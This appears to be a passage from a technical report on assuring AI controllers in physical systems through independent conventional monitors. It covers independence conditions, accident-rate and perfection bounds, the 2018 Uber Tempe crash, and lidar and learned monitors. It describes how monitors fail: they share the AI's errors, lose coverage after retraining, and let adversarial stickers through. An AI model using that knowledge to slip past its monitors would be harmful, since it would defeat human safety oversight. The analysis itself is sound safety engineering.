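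Engineers first list every route from the AI to the monitor, including data, power, timing, shared equipment and people. They then remove each route, make it one-way or limit its effect. For example, the trip can send its temperature reading to the AI through an output that has no return wire. The absence of that wire is stronger evidence of independence than a software permission, which a later update might change.

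Next, testers replace the AI with a program that sends the most damaging commands it can, floods the network, fills the computer's memory and stops halfway through a message. The monitor has to act within its response time in every case. These tests cannot cover everything the AI might do, so they support the design argument but do not replace it.

The argument for independence still holds after the AI is retrained, provided that the new version has the same connections and permissions. It no longer holds if the AI is given a new tool or remote access, even if the model stays the same.

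Adelard also wants evidence that the AI's failures do not put undue stress on the safety system. An AI that often fails or raises false alarms can burden operators and other equipment even if it has no connection to the trip. The argument therefore needs a limit on how many demands the AI creates, and a plan for when it exceeds that limit.

Adelard distinguishes failures that conventional monitors easily detect from "plausible but wrong" failures, which may go unnoticed until they affect other systems. Non-interference does not help with the second kind. In the experiment by Terrosi and colleagues, the monitor had its own sensor and contained no AI, but its coverage still fell as the network changed. An AI that controls equipment always influences which hazards arise, so the safety case also needs evidence of the monitor's coverage.

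### Conditions for independence

If the monitor fails a necessary condition, the assessor should give it no credit for the hazards that failure affects. The factors that are matters of degree determine how much credit is reasonable.

| Condition | Status |
|---|---|
| The AI cannot block, delay or undo the monitor's action | Necessary |
| The AI cannot make the monitor's settings more lenient | Necessary |
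| The monitor does not rely on the AI's local model to detect the hazard | Necessary, unless separate evidence justifies the particular AI output |
| No single sensor failure both misleads the AI and disables the monitor | Necessary, unless the sensor's own failure rate is acceptable |
| Losing a shared supply leads to a safe state or switches in a tested reserve | Necessary |
| The monitor can act in time against the fastest hazard the AI can create | Necessary |
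| Engineers recheck coverage after each retraining | Necessary if coverage depends on the kind of AI failure |
| The monitor and the AI use different sensing principles | Matter of degree |
| Different people analysed the hazards for the monitor and the AI | Matter of degree |
| Maintenance uses different staff, instruments and dates | Matter of degree |
| The AI creates no more demands than the monitor's design assumed | Matter of degree |
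| Coverage is similar across all known kinds of AI failure | Matter of degree |

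## How reliable are the AI and its monitor together?

An accident happens when the AI fails dangerously and the monitor does not stop the consequences. Let λ be the number of dangerous AI failures per year and c the monitor's coverage, the share of them that it can stop. The rest, a fraction 1 − c, lead to accidents even if the monitor works exactly as its engineers built it. Within its coverage the monitor can still break down, for example because a valve sticks, and the probability of that is its pfd, p. The accident rate is therefore

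λ × [(1 − c) + c × p].

Suppose the heated vessel's AI controller fails dangerously 0.5 times a year and the trip has a pfd of 0.001. If the trip covers every such failure, the vessel has 0.0005 accidents a year, or one in 2,000 years. If it covers 99% of them, the uncovered failures cause 0.005 accidents a year, about ten times as many as the trip's own failures cause. The total is then about 0.0055 accidents a year, or one in 180 years.

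| Coverage | Accidents per year, pfd 0.01 | Accidents per year, pfd 0.001 | Accidents per year, pfd 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.00005 |
| 99.9% | 0.0055 | 0.0010 | 0.00055 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 0.0055 | 0.0050 |
| 90% | 0.055 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

At 99% coverage, cutting the trip's pfd to a tenth reduces the accident rate only from 0.0055 to 0.0050. If an extra temperature sensor at the far end of the vessel raised coverage to 99.9%, the rate would fall to 0.0010 with the original pfd.

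Coverage is also hard to demonstrate. By the failure-free formula, showing 99% coverage with 99% confidence requires the monitor to stop about 460 dangerous AI failures without missing one. These must be a random sample of the failures that this version of the AI causes. At 0.5 failures a year, one plant would need about 900 years to produce that many, so testers have to generate them in a simulator. Terrosi and colleagues explain that engineers like to estimate the AI's failure rate and the monitor's coverage separately because this takes much less testing than measuring the accident rate directly. They call this solution illusory for an AI that keeps changing, since retraining can lower the coverage.

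### The pfd for demands that the AI causes

The p in the formula is the trip's pfd on the demands that the AI creates, which may differ from the pfd in the trip's existing safety case. Testers may have simulated pump failures, in which the temperature rises steadily. An AI could switch the heater on and off rapidly, and the trip might handle that less well. Shared causes also raise p, to about 0.011 in the earlier example, where 1% of the AI's dangerous failures shared a cause with a failure of the trip. With full coverage, the accident rate is then 0.0055, the same as for a trip with separate causes of failure and 99% coverage.

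An assessor should count each missed failure only once. Terrosi and colleagues treated every crash the monitor did not prevent as a gap in coverage, whether the monitor had overlooked the obstacle or braked unsuccessfully. With coverage measured this way, the accident rate is λ × (1 − c), and adding a pfd for the same failures would count them twice.

The formula also leaves out accidents that do not begin with the AI. If the coolant pump fails once in ten years and the trip's pfd for those demands is 0.001, that adds 0.0001 accidents a year. The monitor can also cause accidents. If there are three false trips a year and one in 10,000 leads to an accident during shutdown or restart, that adds 0.0003 accidents a year. Terrosi and colleagues mention that training could make this worse for cars, because the AI might learn bold manoeuvres that it would complete safely but that prompt the monitor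 to brake hard in front of other traffic.

### When the AI calls on the monitor too often

A trip can break without anyone noticing until the next test or demand. If such hidden faults appear μ times a year and a test every T years reveals them, the average pfd of a single channel is about μT/2, as *Les Probabilités Défaillance comme Indicateurs de Performance des Barrières Techniques de Sécurité* (2009) derives. A trip with 0.002 hidden faults a year and an annual test therefore has a pfd of 0.001. Multiplying this by the number of demands works only when demands are rare. The case study in *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) assumes at most one demand a year, which is also HSE's limit.

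Now suppose the AI fails dangerously 100 times a year. With full coverage, the formula predicts 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 accidents a year. But the trip breaks only once in 500 years. When it does, the next AI failure arrives after about four days and causes an accident, and the accident reveals the fault. Hidden faults therefore cannot cause more than 0.002 accidents a year. If demands arrive at random, the rate is

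μ × [1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)],

where the square bracket is the chance that a demand arrives before the next test.

| Dangerous AI failures per year | Accidents per year from λ × pfd | Accidents per year from hidden faults |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.0004 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.0018 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.0020 |

At 100 demands a year, the useful measure is the trip's failure rate, 0.002 a year or about 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The annual test is of almost no use, because a demand almost always reveals a fault before the test does. Testing would help only if it were more frequent than the demands.

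Design faults behave differently. If the trip's logic mishandles one in 1,000 of the situations that the AI creates, 100 demands a year cause 0.1 accidents a year. The demands may also stop being independent. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) defines a demand on a reactor protection system as the whole course of events from leaving safe operation to shutdown. Such events are usually months apart, so treating them as independent is reasonable. But if an AI repeats its mistake an hour after each restart, the demands closely resemble each other, and a trip that mishandles one will probably mishandle the next.

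### A monitor that may have no design faults

Some monitors are so simple that their engineers can plausibly claim they contain no design faults. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, worked out how much reliability such a claim can justify. They started from Sizewell B, where the primary protection system has about 100,000 lines of code and nobody could credibly call it faultless. The secondary system is hard-wired and does much less.

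Littlewood and Rushby call a channel perfect if it will never violate its critical safety requirements, however long it operates. Let channel A be an AI with a pfd of p_A, and let channel B be a simple conventional channel that has a probability p_B of being imperfect. Either channel can bring the plant to a safe state, so the pair fails only if both fail on the same demand. Since B can fail only if it is imperfect,

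P(A and B fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A × p_B.

The last step multiplies two probabilities without assuming that the channels fail independently. Whether B contains a fault is settled before the demand arrives and is the same for every demand, so once p_A is known, learning that B is imperfect gives no information about whether A will fail on this particular demand. Zhao and colleagues picture two urns, one holding every possible demand and the other every program that B's developers might have written. Drawing a demand on which A fails does not change the chance of drawing a faulty program.

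Two ordinary channels fail together too often because the same demands are hard for both. The bound already covers the worst case, because it assumes that an imperfect B fails on every demand that A fails on.

If the AI has a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.01 and the monitor has a 0.001 probability of being imperfect, the pair's pfd is at most 0.00001. This figure is an average over two possibilities, and an actual plant may not have that pfd. The pair never fails through a design fault if the monitor is perfect, but may fail once in a hundred demands if it is imperfect. If a company installs the same design in 500 plants, the monitor will be perfect in all of them or in none.

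If the assessor makes no claim about the AI, p_A is 1 and the bound is 0.001. That is a hundred times weaker, but retraining the AI cannot invalidate it as long as the requirements for B stay the same.

A claim of perfection also does not weaken as the number of demands grows. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, point out that a 99% chance of surviving 100 demands requires a probability of failure on demand of about 0.0001, and surviving 10,000 requires about 0.000001. A monitor with a 0.001 probability of imperfection has at least a 99.9% chance of never failing through a design fault, however many demands the AI causes.

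### Doubts about both channels

The proof treats p_A and p_B as known numbers, but an assessor has only opinions about them, and one discovery can change both. If the AI fails a test because its developers misread a requirement, the monitor's developers may have misread it too. Littlewood and Rushby set aside a probability C for faults of this kind and assume that the pair then fails on every demand. If C captures all the links between the assessor's opinions about the two channels, the bound becomes

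C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B,

where P_A and P_B are the assessor's average estimates when there is no shared fault. They suggest 0.00001 as a plausible and conservative value for C. In the example, this doubles the bound to 0.00002. If the assessor can only justify a C of 0.0001, the bound is 0.00011, and improving either channel makes hardly any difference. Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge that C may be too crude for systems that need extremely low failure probabilities, because it combines real common causes with mere dependence between opinions.

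Another approach, by Littlewood and Povyakalo, avoids C. Littlewood and Rushby summarise its rule as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95% confident that p_A is below 0.0001 and 90% confident that p_B is below 0.0001, then the assessor can be at least 85% confident that both are true, however the opinions are linked, and therefore that the pair's pfd is below 0.00000001.

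Such a small number can be misleading, because the remaining 15% may include much worse values. Zhao and colleagues (2017) consider an assessor who is 95% confident that p_A is below 0.00001 and 95% confident that the monitor's probability of imperfection is below 0.01. If both probabilities could be as high as 1 in the other 5%, the pair's average pfd could be about 0.05. If the assessor is also certain that they are no higher than 0.001 and 0.1 respectively, the average is at most about 0.000005. Slides by Strigini (2025) show the same effect for a single claim, where a 90% chance that the failure probability is 10⁻⁷ and a 10% chance that it is 0.01 give an average of about 0.001.

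Strigini suggests looking for a backup claim, a weaker figure that would hold even if the main claim were wrong. For a monitor, the backup claim could be that even an imperfect version would fail on at most one demand in a hundred. About 460 failure-free demands, drawn from those the AI causes, would support this at 99% confidence. The monitor's pfd is then roughly 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, the same as the bound for the pair when the AI's pfd is 0.01, so the assessor can rely on tests of the simple monitor instead of a claim about the AI. But the assessor cannot multiply all three figures to get 0.0000001, because that would assume that the AI and an imperfect monitor fail independently.

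### Evidence of perfection

The best evidence comes from a small design that engineers can examine completely. Littlewood and Rushby list as evidence a formal specification that demonstrably captures the safety requirements, a proof that the software meets it, and tests without failures. Engineers can also generate the monitor's code automatically from the formal requirements. Even a computer-checked proof leaves doubt about the specification, the tools and anything the proof did not cover, such as sensors. Littlewood and Rushby consider probabilities of imperfection between 0.01 and 0.0001 credible, though they admit that nobody had experience assessing them. The 0.001 in the example is in the middle of that range but is still a judgement.

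A single failure in the final tests refutes the claim, and Littlewood and Rushby would then require a completely new channel. A neural network is a poor candidate, as *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) also concludes, because many known attacks can make it give a wrong answer.

Passing tests is weak evidence of perfection by itself. A monitor that fails once in a billion demands will pass any feasible test almost as surely as a perfect one. Zhao and colleagues (2017) therefore also consider a "quasi-perfect" channel, whose pfd is at most some tiny number ε. The bound becomes

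ε × (1 − p_B) + p_A × p_B,

where p_B is now the probability that the channel is worse than ε. They suggest choosing ε so that the channel would probably never fail in its lifetime. For two demands a year over 50 years, ε can be about 0.0001. If the AI causes 100 demands a year, it has to be about 0.000002.

The record of the developers' earlier products can reduce doubt about their development process. Zhao and colleagues (2018) give a simplified example in which every imperfect product has a 0.001 probability of failure on demand. The assessor starts with a 5% doubt that the process produces perfect software at least 90% of the time, and a 10% doubt that it does so at least 99% of the time. If ten similar products have each handled 10,000 demands without failure, the 5% doubt falls to 2.1%. Fifty such products reduce it to 0.05%, but few companies have built fifty similar monitors. If the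 original ten had each handled a million demands without failure, the doubt would still be 2.1%, because 10,000 demands would already have exposed nearly every imperfect product.

### Missing hazards and broken parts

A monitor is perfect only relative to its requirements. If the vessel can burst from high pressure but the requirements cover only temperature, a perfect temperature trip won't prevent the burst. Littlewood and Rushby describe an American Airlines Airbus A300 that stalled repeatedly in 1997. A monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data, as its requirements specified. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover.

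They explain that such a requirement is only an indicator of the real danger and works better on some demands than on others, so an assessor has to measure its quality as a reliability. In the accident formula, dangerous AI failures that the requirements do not capture reduce the coverage c. False alarms need a separate probability of imperfection. Littlewood and Rushby consider a probability of 0.001 useful for missed failures, but where a false alarm is dangerous they would want something like 0.000001, unless tests show that even an imperfect monitor would rarely raise one.

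They also leave random hardware faults out of their calculation. A relay can weld shut even if the circuit design is flawless, so the assessor has to add the probability of such faults.

For an AI controller watched by a monitor, Littlewood and Rushby replace the AI's pfd with its failure rate. Their bound on the accident rate is the AI's failure rate times the monitor's probability of imperfection, plus the rate of failures from shared sensors and other shared mechanisms. Adding the gaps in coverage and the hardware faults gives these figures for the vessel:

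| Cause of accidents | Assumption | Accidents per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards outside the monitor's coverage | 1% of 0.5 AI failures a year | 0.005 |
| Random hardware faults in the monitor | Pfd of 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| Design faults in the monitor | 0.001 probability of imperfection | 0.0005 |
| Shared sensors and mechanisms | One dangerous failure in 10,000 years | 0.0001 |
| Total | | 0.0061 |

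Proving the monitor's software correct can remove at most 0.0005 of this total. A better hazard analysis could remove up to ten times as much.

### When the AI needs a figure of its own

Whether the safety case needs a figure for the AI's failure rate depends mainly on coverage. Suppose the vessel may have at most 0.001 accidents a year and the trip's pfd is 0.001. Dividing this accident limit by the term in square brackets in the accident formula gives the highest AI failure rate the operator can accept.

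| Coverage | Permitted dangerous AI failures |
|---|---|
| 100% | One a year |
| 99% | One in 11 years |
| 90% | One in 101 years |

With full coverage, the operator needs only a modest limit on how often the AI causes trouble and can enforce it by taking the AI out of service after repeated trips. At 99% coverage, the required rate is about the lowest that IEC 61511 allows an operator to claim for a control system not built to the standard. At 90%, the required rate is well below that minimum, so the operator has to improve the monitor or build the AI to the standard.

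Bloomfield and Rushby describe a range of designs, from those that give the AI no credit to those that rely on it completely. They compare the cautious end to how engineers have long used commercial software of uncertain origin in critical systems, by surrounding it with components they trust more. Engineers then need only weak assumptions about the AI, such as a limit on how often it fails.

In Pai's aircraft example, no such arrangement relieves the network that detects "No Entry" signs, because the warning depends on that network. Pai starts from a limit of 0.001 losses of the warning per flight hour. A fault tree, which traces how component failures combine, allots 0.0004 per flight to missed signs. Pai halves this to 0.0002 per sign because an aircraft meets two signs on an average flight. This limit applies to the component's final decision, which is based on 12 images in sequence,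 so missing a sign in one image is not necessarily a failure.

### Operating records

An operator can often measure an AI's dangerous failure rate in service, because the monitor turns most dangerous failures into harmless interventions that can be counted. Suppose a group of identical plants has run for a total of 20 plant-years, and the monitors have stopped ten dangerous AI failures by tripping the plant. The best estimate of the failure rate is 0.5 per plant-year, and if failures occur at random at a constant rate, the operator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.85. With 99% coverage and a pfd of 0.001, the accident rate is then at most about 0.009 per plant-year. Demonstrating that accident rate directly would take more than 300 plant-years without an accident.

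The count leaves out failures that the monitor cannot detect, which appear only as accidents or near misses. It may also include cases in which the AI would have corrected itself. Including those cases overstates the failure rate, which is cautious, but using them to estimate coverage would overstate the monitor's effectiveness.

The AI can also run in shadow mode, where it receives live data but its outputs control nothing. This suits a component that recognises objects, since engineers can check its answers later. Shadow mode reveals less about a controller, because the plant never reaches the states that the AI's commands would have led to.

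A single failure rate from either kind of record can mislead. Suppose an object detector fails once in 10,000 encounters in dry weather and once in 100 in heavy rain. Its average failure rate is 0.0002 per encounter at a site where it rains heavily 1% of the time, and 0.0021, about ten times as high, where it rains heavily 20% of the time. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) therefore keeps a separate record for each combination of conditions, such as rain at night, and weights the results by how often each combination occurs. With n observations of success or failure, the method typically assigns a share of 2/(n + 2) to uncertainty, which is 20% after eight observations and 0.1% after 1,998. If the system is only 70% sure that it was raining, the record for rain counts 0.7 of an observation.

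Herd and colleagues tried this on a network that detects people in driving scenes and found weak spots and gaps in the data that a single average had hidden. The method still assumes that the failure probability is roughly constant within each set of conditions. It also covers only one component at a time, so it does not show how often the AI and its monitor fail together.

Each retrained version needs a new record, unless the operator can carry over some of the old evidence. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) studies how to combine statistical evidence with a claim that a new system improves on an earlier one. For an AI behind a monitor, that claim has to cover the failures that get past the monitor. In the driving experiment, those failures became more frequent even as the network improved.

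## What if the monitor cannot see the hazard without AI?

The heated vessel's trip needs only a temperature sensor. An unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a fixed block of airspace is almost as easy to guard, because ordinary navigation and guidance systems can find its position and turn it back. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that engineers could confine many robots to such "virtual cages". But no conventional instrument gives a reading such as "pedestrian, 30 metres ahead" or "runway, slightly left". Engineers usually have to train a model to find these in sensor data, and a monitor that relies on that model can make the same kinds of mistake as the AI it checks.

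Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish the local model of the surroundings from a domain model, which represents how things in those surroundings behave. A car's domain model includes braking distances and tyre grip. Engineers can write a monitor's domain model by hand and verify it, so most of the difficulty is in the local model.

### The 2018 Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself at about 72 km/h killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the system had reported no sensor failures. Radar had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact.

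The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and switched between the two several times. It then classified her as a bicycle, an unknown object, and a bicycle again. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would continue along that lane. It did not predict that she would enter the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact.

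The car had enough time to stop. It was 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact and needed only about 42 metres, even with the software's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake. The software was designed to change course or brake when another object's predicted path crossed the car's. That rule is sensible, but a separate monitor applying it to the same local model would not have braked any earlier.

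The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and then suppressed braking for a full second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. It relied on the human operator to intervene, but she had been looking down while her phone streamed a television show. The Volvo's factory-fitted collision-avoidance system was inactive because it was designed to switch off during automated driving. If the car had reached the software's braking limit of 7 m/s² as soon as the software recognised the emergency, it would have hit the pedestrian at about 30 km/h instead of 63. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it, and to brake at the permitted maximum even when a collision is unavoidable.

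### Eight ways to arrange the AI and its guards

Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight designs by what an assessor could justifiably claim about each. They call a system assured if there are good reasons to believe that its harmful failures will stay below a stated rate. An unassurable system may work well most of the time, but nobody can justify such a claim about its failure rate.

| Arrangement | Rating | Reason |
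|---|---|---|
| AI perceives and acts alone | Unassured | Nothing limits the effect of its mistakes |
| AI with a conventional backup that has its own perception | Assured | The backup does not depend on the AI |
| AI with a conventional check on its actions, using the AI's local model | Unassurable | Engineers can verify the check but not the local model |
| AI with both the action check and the backup | Assured | The backup supports the claim, and the action check reduces the demands on it |
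| A second AI perception system builds a separate local model for the action check | Unassurable | Neither local model is assured |
| Different AI perception systems build one local model, which the AI and the action check share | Weakly assured | Diversity gives some reason to trust the local model |
| The previous arrangement with a conventional backup | Assured | The backup supports the claim, and there is some assurance that demands on it will be fewer |
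| The previous arrangement with several backups for different conditions | Assured | Each backup suits its conditions, provided an assured detector selects the right one |

Every assured arrangement includes a conventional backup that can detect the hazard without AI. Such a backup is realistic for a geofenced aircraft. For a self-driving car, Bloomfield and Rushby add that the operator must separately justify how many hazards the backup covers and why its interventions are acceptable.

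The different ratings for separate and combined local models are debatable. If the action check has its own perception system, the car misses a pedestrian only if both systems do. Combining their outputs can lose a person that one system detected, and Uber's method of combining radar, lidar and camera data contributed to the constant reclassification in Tempe. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that two local models are not assured unless something compares them, and that it is hard to manage two models without false alarms. But for missed hazards, separate models seem at least as good. In both designs, the credit depends on how often the two perception systems fail together, which is as hard to establish as for any other pair of AI channels.

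### Detecting obstacles by geometry

One way to get a conventional backup is to give it an easier perception task. In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) reviewed public reports on four fatal crashes of cars under automated control. In three, the system had not detected a truck, a trailer or a roadside crash cushion. The fourth was the Tempe crash. They concluded that a backup should concentrate on whether an obstacle exists, and showed that it doesn't have to know what the obstacle is. A path avoids every obstacle if it avoids the total area they occupy, so the backup can ignore which part of that area is a truck and which is a wall.

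The backup can ignore other details too. An obstacle's height matters only if the car might fit underneath it. Vehicles completely hidden behind a wall don't matter, because a car that avoids the wall also avoids them. The design needs a strict limit only on errors that place an obstacle too far away, since the car may then brake too late. If the backup places an obstacle too close, the car only loses time.

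The backup uses lidar and an existing geometric algorithm called Depth Clustering. A rotating lidar has a vertical stack of lasers, each at a fixed angle. With the sensor at height H, a beam pointing down at angle ξ has a height above flat ground of

H − D tan ξ

at horizontal distance D. In each direction, the algorithm starts with the lowest beam, which must hit the road, and calculates the slope of the line from each point to the next one up. On a flat road the slope is zero. If it suddenly changes by more than a threshold, here 10°, the algorithm marks the point as part of an obstacle.

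Bansal and colleagues prove that the algorithm detects an upright obstacle on flat ground if and only if either two successive beams hit it, or one beam hits it and the line from the last road point to that point is steeper than 10°. When two beams hit the obstacle, the line between those points has a slope of 90° because the surface is vertical. The slope goes from 0° on the road to 90° on the obstacle in two steps, so at least one step must be 45° or more, well above the threshold.

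This gives the smallest obstacle that the algorithm is certain to detect at each distance. One example sensor has 64 lasers spread over 20°. If they are evenly spaced, neighbouring beams are about 28 cm apart vertically at a distance of 50 metres, so at least two hit any upright obstacle taller than about 55 cm. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022), which introduced the analysis, simplifies such results to a linear rule, under which the algorithm always detects an obstacle of height y at distance x if y ≥ kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings.

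The line also gives a safe speed. A car that brakes at 7 m/s² after a half-second delay can drive at up to about 83 km/h if it only has to stop for objects taller than 55 cm. If it also has to stop for objects 10 cm tall, which this sensor is certain to detect only within about 9 metres, its limit is about 30 km/h. An assessor can check each step of this calculation, but cannot do the same for a neural network's detection range.

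The guarantee holds only if the beams return from the obstacle, which they may not do if its surface is transparent, very absorbent or highly reflective. The obstacle must also be wide enough for the beams to hit it, which for this sensor means almost 18 cm at 75 metres, and its surface must be steeper than the 10° threshold. Bansal and colleagues extend the proof to sloping surfaces, sloping roads and obstacles with a gap underneath.

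Weather is a more serious problem. By their rule of thumb, haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. A range of 75 metres becomes 7.5 metres in haze, which limits the car to about 26 km/h with the same brakes. In dense fog the range is under a metre and the guarantee no longer applies, because even the lowest beam travels more than six metres before it reaches the road. The car therefore needs a reliable way to measure visibility, which they leave to other work.

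*Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) adapts the method to air taxis. It requires obstacles to be too large to fit between the laser beams, and guarantees detection of any obstacle that returns two consecutive points. The method therefore doesn't depend on a road, but the landing aircraft still needs a safe action to take once it detects an obstacle.

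### Letting the backup use some of the AI's outputs

A backup that cannot distinguish lanes may brake for a car parked safely beside the road. The cooperative version, *Synergistic Simplex*, reduces this problem by letting the backup use the AI's lane detection. The backup then brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for obstacles in neighbouring lanes, and ignores the rest.

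The paper proves that an error in the AI's obstacle detection cannot by itself cause a collision, as long as the backup works within its limits. It also proves that the backup must not use any AI output that obstacle detection depends on. For example, if one program prepares the sensor data for both the AI's obstacle detector and the backup, a fault in that program could cause errors in both.

The guarantee does not cover simultaneous errors in lane and obstacle detection. Let a be the chance that the lane error alone leads to an accident, b the chance that the missed obstacle does so without a backup, and s the chance that the lane error makes the backup fail to stop for the obstacle. If both errors occur, the accident probabilities are:

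| Design | Accident probability | With a = 0.1, b = 0.9, s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | a + (1 − a)b | 0.91 |
| Cooperative backup | a + (1 − a)bs | 0.505 |
| Backup that ignores lanes | a | 0.1 |

*Synergistic Simplex* describes the extra risk from cooperation as marginal. With these illustrative numbers it is fivefold, so the claim depends on the two errors rarely occurring together. That is harder to assume in the paper's driving experiments, where one end-to-end model supplied both outputs.

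The experiments used the CARLA simulator, with ten runs for each design in each scenario. In one scenario, the AI failed to detect a stationary obstacle in the car's lane. The car crashed in every run with the AI alone and in none with either backup. In the other scenario, the undetected obstacle was in a neighbouring lane, and the car never crashed. With the AI alone, it finished its route in all ten runs, taking 10.5 seconds. It finished only once with the backup that ignored lanes and seven times with the cooperative backup, and those successful runs took about 15 seconds.

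A separate experiment in another simulator tested the link in the opposite direction, with the backup telling the AI's planner where the obstacle was. The planner got past an obstacle in its lane in 29 of 39 runs. It succeeded when it began changing lanes before the car reached the zone where the backup brakes.

All these results assume working sensors and stationary obstacles. The guarantee also holds for obstacles moving away from the car, so it suits a motorway with separated traffic. It would not have covered the pedestrian in Tempe, because she was walking into the car's path. *Synergistic Simplex* acknowledges crossing traffic as an open problem. This is a large gap for city driving, where a backup has to predict where people will go as well as detect them.

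### Learned monitors for landing aircraft

Lidar geometry helps little in finding a runway, which is flat and may be kilometres away. Dario and colleagues tested three monitors that instead judge, for each image, whether to trust a runway-finding network's answer. Together, the monitors caught only about half of the network's errors. The network was trained on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested on images of 79 others.

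The monitor inside the network compares each detection with past correct ones. During training, it records the values in the last layer before the output whenever the network finds a runway correctly. It groups these values into clusters and draws a box around each. In operation, it rejects a detection whose values fall outside all the boxes.

The published rates translate into these numbers for every 1,000 images, of which the network got 202 wrong and 798 right:

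| Monitor | Wrong answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 46 | 156 | 159 |
| Image properties | 41 | 161 | 150 |
| Values inside the network | 40 | 162 | 66 |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 |

Together, the monitors rejected about three right answers for every wrong one. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors that reduce availability this much are not ready for safety-critical use. An approach produces many images, so a real system could wait for several consistent answers. But the experiment treated every image separately and doesn't show how often errors persist from one image to the next.

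The monitor did worse on damaged images. Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 816 of every 1,000 images. The monitor inside it rejected only 47 of those errors, or 6%, compared with 20% of the errors on ordinary images. It also rejected 85 of the 184 right answers, or 46%, so it was much more likely to reject a right answer than a wrong one. An assessor who had measured the monitor's coverage on clear images would have overestimated it threefold for the conditions in which the network made the most errors.

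Dario and colleagues explain that a monitor that relies on the network's internal workings is sensitive to the same disturbances as the network. The image-property monitor rejected every image with that much noise. But when a moderate frosted-glass effect made the network wrong on 386 of every 1,000 images, this monitor caught only 60 of those errors.

### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

The image-property monitor is one of a group of methods, often called out-of-distribution detectors, that check whether an input resembles the training data. These detectors appeal to developers because they work without access to the right answer.

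In *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025) used such a detector, SafeML, in a simulated line of cars following a human-driven vehicle. A neural network reads speed-limit signs, and SafeML measures how far the red, green and blue values in the new image are from those in the training images. It then estimates by random resampling how often ordinary variation would produce a distance at least as large. If that probability is 1% or less for any colour, SafeML marks the network's answer as unreliable. A statistical model combines this result with the car's speed, its distance from the next car and the quality of its sensors, and can switch the car to a simpler form of adaptive cruise control.

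Detecting unfamiliar images is useful against a dirty lens or unusual light. But the network may handle some unfamiliar images easily and still be fooled by familiar ones. Bloomfield and Rushby note that small stickers can make an image classifier misread a traffic sign. The stickers may hardly change the image's overall colours, so a detector based on colour could accept it.

A detector and the network it protects can also share a mistake through their training data. If annotators never labelled people sitting on kerbs, the network learns to ignore them, and the detector learns that such scenes are normal and raises no alarm. A detector that uses the network's internal values can also miss a hazard because the network missed it. If the network processes a pedestrian in dark clothing in the same way as an empty road, the detector receives values that look like those of an empty road.

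To claim coverage for the detector, the developer has to test it on the network's actual errors. A good score at separating unusual images from ordinary ones is not enough. Training the detector on different data from the network removes one shared cause of failure, and giving it a different sensor removes another.

### Crude guards and capable guards

An emergency brake that reacts to any large obstacle is easier to assure than an AI monitor, but it covers fewer hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic emergency braking was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at junctions. They also cite a US study that sorted accidents into 37 categories. They point to dozens of incidents in San Francisco in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency services, a harm that a brake cannot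 prevent and may cause.

They also report the opposing argument, that the variety of accidents matters less in the final second before a crash because only a few responses are left, mainly braking and swerving. A small set of simple guards might then be enough. This is plausible for reducing the severity of crashes, but preventing them often requires earlier action. In Tempe, a guard that reacted only to obstacles already in the lane would have had less than two seconds to respond.

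A capable AI monitor could act earlier, but false alarms become a problem when real dangers are rare. Suppose a car's AI overlooks a dangerous obstacle once in 10,000 encounters, and a monitor catches 90% of these mistakes but also raises an alarm in 1% of ordinary encounters. In 10,000 encounters, the monitor will typically prevent at most one accident and raise about 100 false alarms. If each alarm causes an emergency stop, other drivers may run into the car. Developers will be tempted to delay the monitor's response, as Uber did.

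The AI must also account for a crude guard. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that a safe manoeuvre may still trigger the emergency brake, so the AI has to choose a less efficient one. If engineers design the AI and the brake separately, the brake may intervene often enough to make the car unusable.

Rejecting the AI's answer is not enough when the system has no safe state to enter. If the monitor rejects the runway detector's output, the aircraft can climb and try again, but it must land before it runs out of fuel. It therefore needs another way to find the runway, such as radio guidance. Such guidance can serve as an independent fallback where it is available, though it also weakens the case for using the camera. Without a fallback, a monitor that rejects 41% of images may leave the aircraft with too little information to land.

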